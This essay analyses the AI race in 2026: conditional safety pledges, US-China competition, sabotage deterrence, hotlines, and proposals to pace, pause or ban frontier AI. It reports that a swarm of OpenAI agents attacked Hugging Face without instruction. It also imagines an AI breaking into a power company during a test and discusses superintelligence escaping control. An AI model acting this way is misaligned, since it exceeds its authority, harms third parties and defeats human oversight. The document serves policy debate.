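Anthropic replaced the unilateral pause with promises that depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safeguards conditional in this way.

| | How rivals affect its safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Whether it adopts the measures in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | None stated |
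| **OpenAI, April 2025** | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards | It expects to carry out its own company plans whatever others do |

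Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A leader in the 2013 race model behaves much the same way without a promise, since it takes as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic's promise could still help by letting nervous competitors know what to expect.

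If all of Anthropic's close competitors can make a strong argument that their own systems are safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can. This could do more good, because such a promise could keep both labs careful in the version of the two-lab example where hurrying adds less speed. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, there would be only a 41% chance that all of them did.

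These promises to delay don't cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which one competitor is careless. Even then, Anthropic would have to publish how dangerous it thinks its own systems are, even if it believes its rivals' systems are worse. If it relied heavily on the argument that they would create the risk anyway, its board and a trust that helps choose the board's members would have to approve the decision.

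OpenAI's clause has a firmer lower limit. It requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the company that prompted the change, so two companies with this rule couldn't keep undercutting each other. Both could sink towards the standard of the most careless developer, but not below it. In March the Center for AI Safety, in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, described the wider danger as a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development prompts companies to weaken their commitments further.

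Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 came before its two rivals' clauses. If the timing suggests that the rivals followed Anthropic's example in publishing safety frameworks, the same reasoning applies to their exceptions.

### The charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on this strategy, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Some want to stop its development and others want to speed it up, so the statement is evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they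 agree on an alternative.

The signatories' main charge is that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety adds that the company presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

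The charge about weakened pledges is correct, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change that the Center for AI Safety cites. Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation of what had failed.

The charge about lobbying has some support. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The proposal is awkward for Anthropic, which counts the laws of two states among the successes of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The head of its federal affairs team replied that the draft put ideas the company had long supported in public into legal language, and that it didn't include everything Anthropic would eventually like to see in law (quoted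 in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Amodei had answered similar criticism that month, when Nathan Calvin, a regulation advocate, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after the leak. Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been the race to the top and admitted that the company had made mistakes, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). In his November essay, he argues that Anthropic should be judged against a world in which it doesn't exist. He thinks its record supports the strategy and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

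Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends AI companies against the suspicion that their warnings are a sales technique, pointing out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and that independent researchers are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a good answer to people who think the danger is invented, but not to the signatories who believe the warnings and object that Anthropic is building the technology anyway.

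Nate Soares, a signatory of the statement and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes an objection that applies even if Anthropic is the safest company in the race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he doesn't know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that make building it seem necessary.

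Amodei has come to support stricter limits on AI. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) advocated limited rules while evidence about the risks accumulated. By November he was proposing legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who have access much like an employee's. He still considers halting AI development entirely neither possible nor desirable.

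Whether such measures are enough depends partly on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz argues that a company can be the best of the available options "and insufficient to meet the moment". If good engineering and a staff that cares about safety can solve the problem, a company like Anthropic may succeed and lead other companies to follow. If the problem is much harder, even the most careful competitor could build something it can't control.

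## The case for winning the race between the United States and China

Amodei's case for competing is mainly about other companies, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That concern comes first in Washington, where officials who want to win the race see China as the main rival. They worry more that someone will make American companies slow down than that the companies will rush.

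### The argument for speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's alignment staff, made the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, the series of essays from June 2024 that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. His argument depends on four claims:

1. Superintelligence would give the state that controls it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
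2. If an authoritarian state got it first, the loss could be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and loyal machines would end that dependence.
3. If democracies held back alone, they would hand over the lead without making anyone safer.
4. A secure lead makes caution affordable. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months on alignment, and a country that is two months ahead can't.

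The first claim requires very fast progress near the end of the race, which Christiano and Hanson doubted. The second can't be tested, but it is plausible, and it is a reason to fear any single owner of superintelligence, including an American one. The third is true only if China would keep racing even if the United States slowed down.

The fourth claim treats speed now as a means to safety later. The 2013 race model supports it. At an enmity of 1, doubling the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. But the leader in that model is a single team, while several competing companies share the American lead. A company that is a year ahead of China and a month ahead of its nearest American competitor can take an extra month for caution before that competitor catches up. The American companies would need a common rule to use the rest of the year for caution. Aschenbrenner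 expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, which would solve the problem of competition between the companies but create other problems.

A country can also lengthen its lead without hurrying its own work or cutting safety tests short. Aschenbrenner thought the American companies' security was so poor that they were in effect giving their secrets to China. Better security and limits on chip exports would both add to the American lead.

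### The Trump administration's version

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In it, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's main measures were to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, sell American AI to allies and enforce chip export controls more strictly. It also included safety work, recommending research on controlling AI systems and government testing of frontier models for national-security risks.

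The plan describes a different prize from Aschenbrenner's. It predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country can win some of these benefits without winning all of them, and the runner-up can try again. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and one of the plan's signatories, wrote on X the following month that forecasts of a rapid takeoff to superintelligence had been wrong and that the leading models were performing at similar levels. If he was right, the country that came second would be worse off, but not permanently, and the case for risking catastrophe to come first would be much weaker.

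The argument became urgent on 12 September 2026, when the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks and other prominent technology figures replied that slowing down would let adversaries without such safety concerns catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies already in front. A refusal wouldn't prove that, because in the two-lab example a lab that sincerely prefers mutual caution still loses by being careful alone.

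Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026). On 29 September he announced a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump considered it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only a start.

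On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so American officials now use "superintelligence" for AI in general, including systems that already exist.

Even if the administration is right about China, its policy follows only half of Aschenbrenner's argument. It tries to preserve the American lead but lets competing companies decide whether to use that lead for safety. Amodei accepts much of the same reasoning, but his argument supports slowing down by less than the lead, while the administration treats the lead as a reason not to slow down at all. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more.

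### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early reply in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of merely talking about one. If leaders describe AI as a contest that one country must win, taking time over safety starts to look unpatriotic, and scientists find it harder to work with colleagues abroad. Other governments may also conclude that they are in a race and start competing.

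This reply assumes that China's effort depends on what Americans say and do. A small calculation shows how much turns on that. Suppose that the United States values a safe American victory at 100 and every other outcome at 0. An American system built in a hurry is safe 70% of the time, and a careful one 90%. If China is racing, the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first by hurrying and a 20% chance by being careful. If China isn't racing, the chances are 95% and 80%. The expected payoffs to the United States are:

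| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States hurries** | 56 | 66.5 |
| **The United States is careful** | 18 | 72 |

If China has already decided whether to race, regardless of what Americans do, then with these payoffs hurrying is better whenever the chance that China is racing exceeds about 13%. Supporters of speed therefore don't have to prove that China is racing.

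If hurrying by America would itself make China race, then hurrying is worth 56, and being careful is worth more than that as long as it keeps the chance of China racing below about 30%. So how much China's choice depends on America's matters more than how likely China is to be racing today.

The historical evidence on this is mixed. In 2016 and 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of Go, a board game that originated in China. The Chinese government published its national AI plan within months of the 2017 win. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Foreign achievements probably did more than foreign speeches to prompt the plan. That supports the idea that each side's progress in a race spurs the other, but it also suggests that softer language alone wouldn't end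 a race. China also had economic and military reasons to develop AI that didn't depend on the United States.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two premises of the argument for speed, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states behave rationally. They argue, for three reasons, that anyone who believes both should refuse to race.

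The first risk is war. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack before the system is finished. The second is loss of control. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could probably also overcome its developers' attempts to restrain it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent this. The third is that a race meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States, because whoever controlled such a system there would no longer need the consent of voters, courts or Congress.

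Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did. This matches the version of the two-lab example in which hurrying adds less speed and both labs might stay careful.

The danger of war is the best supported of the three, because it follows almost directly from the decisive advantage that supporters of racing assume. China would still have to recognise in time that the United States was about to gain that advantage, and prefer war with a nuclear power to the risk of defeat. The argument about control is weaker than it looks, because a system's power alone doesn't make it uncontrollable. Nuclear arsenals could destroy the states that own them, yet those states have kept control of them for 80 years. Unlike an arsenal, a superintelligence would have aims of its own if alignment failed, so the argument depends on how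 hard alignment is. Someone confident that American companies can solve it would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, in which case there is no trust dilemma.

The argument about democracy is also conditional. Laws could divide control of a superintelligence among several institutions, but a country would have to pass them before it built the system, and it is less likely to do that if it is rushing.

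### Rivals that would sabotage the winner

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. A state that saw another approaching superintelligence would first spy on the project, then damage its training runs with covert cyberattacks. If these failed, it could attack power plants or bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

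On this theory, an American crash programme to build superintelligence would fail because China would sabotage it. A huge data centre is impossible to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors still want the United States to stay competitive in AI generally, make its own chips, and keep advanced ones away from terrorists and hostile states, but without making a final bid for control over everyone else.

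The theory needs four things to be true:

- Each side can see how close the other is to superintelligence.
- Sabotage would delay a project by more than a few weeks.
- The victim wouldn't answer with a larger war.
- Both sides know roughly which projects would provoke an attack.

The first and last are the most doubtful. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving customers or training a system to improve itself. Progress could also come from a better algorithm, which needs no new building. During the Cold War, each side would have known that a nuclear attack had happened because cities would have been burning. There is no equally clear sign that a company has begun recursive self-improvement, so a nervous government might strike too early or too late. Sabotage is also less effective if a developer can spread its work over many sites or restore it from copies.

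Even an imperfect threat of sabotage weakens the case for speed, though. If there is a one-in-three chance that China would successfully sabotage an American project near the end, the expected value of racing to win falls by a third, before counting the harm from any war that follows. The threat of American sabotage should also discourage China from racing, which would make it safer for the United States to hold back.

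### What China is trying to build

Chinese policy documents show a government that wants to lead in AI. They contain much less evidence that it is racing to superintelligence.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan for AI leadership that had worried Musk, and the plan's measurable targets were for the size of the industry. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that runs a chatbot, so the same sentence can read as a bid for supremacy or as industrial policy, depending on the translation.

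More recent documents focus on putting AI to use. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected a single breakthrough to decide the race would have little reason to make adoption its main target.

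Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and that the American ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final aim. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI infrastructure over three years. These statements contradict the claim that nobody in China is pursuing superintelligence. But Chinese companies, like American ones, say such things partly to attract investors and staff, and a company's goal does not prove that there is a state programme.

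Specialists disagree about China's approach to AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's leaders saw AI as a winner-takes-all race to AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is pursuing AGI by other routes. They pointed to state-backed work on AI that learns from the physical world, which observers who look only for giant language models could miss.

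The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had taken a harder line in November 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The recommendation shows what American officials feared, but it is not itself evidence that China had a crash programme.

Evidence from autumn 2026 is also mixed. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" seen at American companies. That weakens the hope that China would slow down if the Americans did, though Open Magazine reports that China was promoting cooperation and rejecting the idea of AI governance as a contest. Chip purchases are more informative than speeches. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a licence, because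 China was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

A government that believed the race would end within a year or two would presumably buy every good chip it could get. China instead seems to have accepted slower progress now in return for independence later, which fits a long contest for economic and military strength better than a sprint to superintelligence. However, Bessent had reason to present American export policy as a success, and Chinese leaders could still change course if they came to share Aschenbrenner's beliefs.

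The evidence therefore doesn't justify confidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but it also doesn't put the chance safely below the 13% in the example above. It better supports the idea that China's choice isn't final.

### The bomb and the missile gap

Supporters of speed often compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A democracy may indeed have to build a terrible weapon because a dictatorship might build it first. But the Manhattan Project also shows that a project started for fear of a rival can continue after the fear turns out to be mistaken. In late 1944, the Allies' own investigators found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because its original reason had gone. His colleagues carried on, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany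 surrendered.

Building the atomic bomb first also gave the United States less of an advantage than supporters of speed expect from superintelligence. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets, which supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on security. A supporter of speed can answer that superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would improve itself during a four-year lead and might make the monopoly permanent. That is a fair reply if takeoff is fast, but it makes the comparison with the bomb much less useful as evidence, because the case for speed then depends on self-improvement, which the bomb lacked.

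Physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they could calculate beforehand that it wouldn't. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for whether a superintelligence would obey them.

Critics of speed prefer the example of the "missile gap", the mistaken fear that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite. Both sides helped create this fear. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellite photographs had disproved the gap. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly because the United States by then had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

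The parallel with AI is good in one respect, because boasts by Chinese companies and warnings by American ones can reinforce each other without either government having reliable information. But fears of a rival are not always exaggerated. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than many Americans expected, so the officials who later assessed its missiles had a recent example of underestimating a rival. AI is partly easier to judge than missiles were, since anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, though outsiders can't test what the developer or the army keeps to itself.

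### The hotline and the autumn summits

In the autumn of 2026 the two governments took their first joint steps on AI incidents while continuing to compete. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, where agreement was least likely. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks.

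Xi then made a state visit to Washington. When it ended, the presidents had signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 26 September, however, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

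A hotline is useful even to governments that intend to keep racing. Suppose an American company's AI breaks into a Chinese power company during a test that has gone wrong. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked them, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. A warning would matter even more if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that states will respond to AI projects with sabotage, because an accident would then be easy to mistake for a deliberate attack. But to give the warning, the side responsible would have to admit the accident and reveal something about its most advanced systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither side has publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

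Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests would make both sides' systems safer without either losing its place in the race, as long as the tests didn't reveal how to build a dangerous capability. But Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and within a week he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

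The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a similar statement in 2024, but only about the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers much more, but it is also harder to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds still counts as involved, and an outsider would struggle to tell that from a real decision.

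None of this slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Amodei also wants to combine chip controls with safety talks, and he welcomed the hotline. The two policies can work together, since a longer American lead leaves more room for caution, but chip controls also give China less reason to discuss the dangers of its best systems with a government that is trying to stop it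 from building better ones.

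## The case for slowing down together or stopping

Chip controls and talks with China don't stop the American companies from racing one another. In September 2026 the leaders of four of them said they wanted to slow down, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training new models. Some critics want the companies to stop altogether, and others doubt that the leaders meant what they said.

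### Why restraint has to be shared

In the two-lab example, if only one lab becomes careful, its payoff falls from 30 to 9 and the risk of disaster barely changes. If both become careful, both do better and the risk drops from 40% to 10%, but neither lab can achieve this alone.

A promise isn't enough in that example, because a lab with a careful rival can still raise its payoff from 45 to 54 by hurrying. Suppose a government fines any lab that hurries. A fine worth more than 9 removes the temptation to cheat on a careful rival, and one worth more than 21 makes it better for a lab to be careful even when its rival hurries. If the government catches only half of the cheats, the fines have to be twice as large. A slowdown therefore needs somebody who can see what the labs are doing and somebody who can punish those that hurry.

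In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that investors push against slowing down. Both companies were preparing in September to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their leaders called for restraint. A common rule wouldn't prevent such a fall, but it would stop investors from moving their money to whichever company refused to slow down. Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

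### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means slowing gains in capability without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops some kind of work, usually the training of more powerful models, for a set time or until developers meet a condition. A ban makes it illegal to build AI above a certain level of capability and has no planned end.

The best argument for pacing is that companies might accept it. Martin describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical. Pacing would add "just enough drag" for people to get the guardrails right. Patients and customers would keep getting better AI, and safety researchers would keep getting new models to study. But without a way to measure speed, a company can say it is pacing while going as fast as it would have anyway.

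A pause is easier to define than a slowdown, since a large training run is either under way or not. It also keeps the danger from growing while people work out what went wrong, which is why regulators ground a type of aircraft after a crash. But companies can keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during a pause. If better algorithms account for half of all progress and work on them continues, a six-month pause in training delays dangerous models by only about three months.

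Supporters of a ban doubt that any fixed amount of extra time will be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence two years later would do just as much harm if nobody knows how to control it by then. A ban would put the burden of proof on developers, and it could leave today's chatbots and medical AI alone. It would have to last a long time and cover every country with enough chips, because a single secret project could defeat it.

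Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safe. The first is a good objection to a ban that binds only democracies, but a worldwide ban would bind authoritarian states too, if anyone could enforce it. The benefits are a reason to want AI eventually. He and Soares disagree mainly about whether careful engineering can make a superintelligence safe, and nobody has yet shown whether it can.

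### From the pause letter to a call for prohibition

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the labs refused. The signatories included Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI earlier that month. No leading company committed to the pause.

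In May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed them to no specific action, which made it easier to sign.

Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He always asked "what would you do with the extra time?", and in his view there was far less to learn from the models of that time than from current ones. He now believes that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

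This is a fair point about alignment experiments, but the signatories also wanted the labs and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. That work didn't require a model capable of deception. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in 2026 could have been learning their job since 2023, and governments could have been writing rules.

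He has also changed his mind about whether a slowdown is possible. As late as January 2026, he thought it was fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

Meanwhile, others had moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. This proposal has an advantage over a six-month pause, because the end of the restriction depends on safety instead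 of a fixed date. But the statement didn't specify who would decide whether the two conditions had been met.

Berkowitz reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Unlike open letters, a law could impose penalties, and it would bind companies whose leaders had signed nothing. An American law couldn't bind Chinese developers, so the case for it depends partly on how China would respond and how far behind its developers are.

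### What the company leaders endorsed on 12 September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had persuaded him: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to.

Three competitors replied within nine hours, and Berkowitz quotes what each wrote:

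- Musk quoted the essay an hour later and added, "Dario is right."
- Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through".

Musk's reply was the most sweeping and the least specific. Altman endorsed the aim of pacing, and Hassabis a direction. In Berkowitz's account, none of the three promised to admit evaluators or keep to a particular speed. They had not endorsed a pause either, since Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter.

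### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei wants governments to require it of them.
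2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of the legal difficulties.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to verify them.

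In the example with fines, the evaluators would catch cheats, but they couldn't fine anyone. If Anthropic's evaluators found that it had broken a promise, they could report it, and customers, staff, investors and governments would decide what, if anything, to do about it.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would even be good at catching cheats. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply to join the company. If they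 earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a stake in the company's success.

Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He treats this as a warning about monitoring without government enforcement. But American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The problem was that Enron chose Andersen and paid it for both the audits and a large amount of consulting. Requiring evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would therefore answer only part of Karpf's objection. A public body would also have to choose them, or pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

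### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A pact between companies to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and an agreement to hold back better models looks similar. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court refused to accept the harm from competition as a defence. Companies that defended a pact by saying that a race makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. Courts are usually more lenient towards shared safety standards than towards limits on output.

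The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. Executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything, and each company may lawfully decide for itself to be as cautious as its rivals. Private meetings to agree on a pace would be much harder to defend.

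Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. A Lawfare contributor argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages leading labs from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

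Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share tests or security methods. But an antitrust exemption for a speed limit would let the leading companies decide among themselves how much competition to allow. Legislation avoids that problem because companies that obey a law haven't made a pact with one another, and competitors may generally lobby Congress together. The antitrust objection is therefore a strong reason to oppose a private deal between the labs, but a weak reason to oppose a limit set by Congress.

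### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and accused them of wanting rules to protect themselves. He also suggested that the whole thing might be "an election-season psyop". Others had accused Amodei of self-interest before his September essay. In June he had warned that the most powerful AI might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* answered that his fears "conveniently crush his competition".

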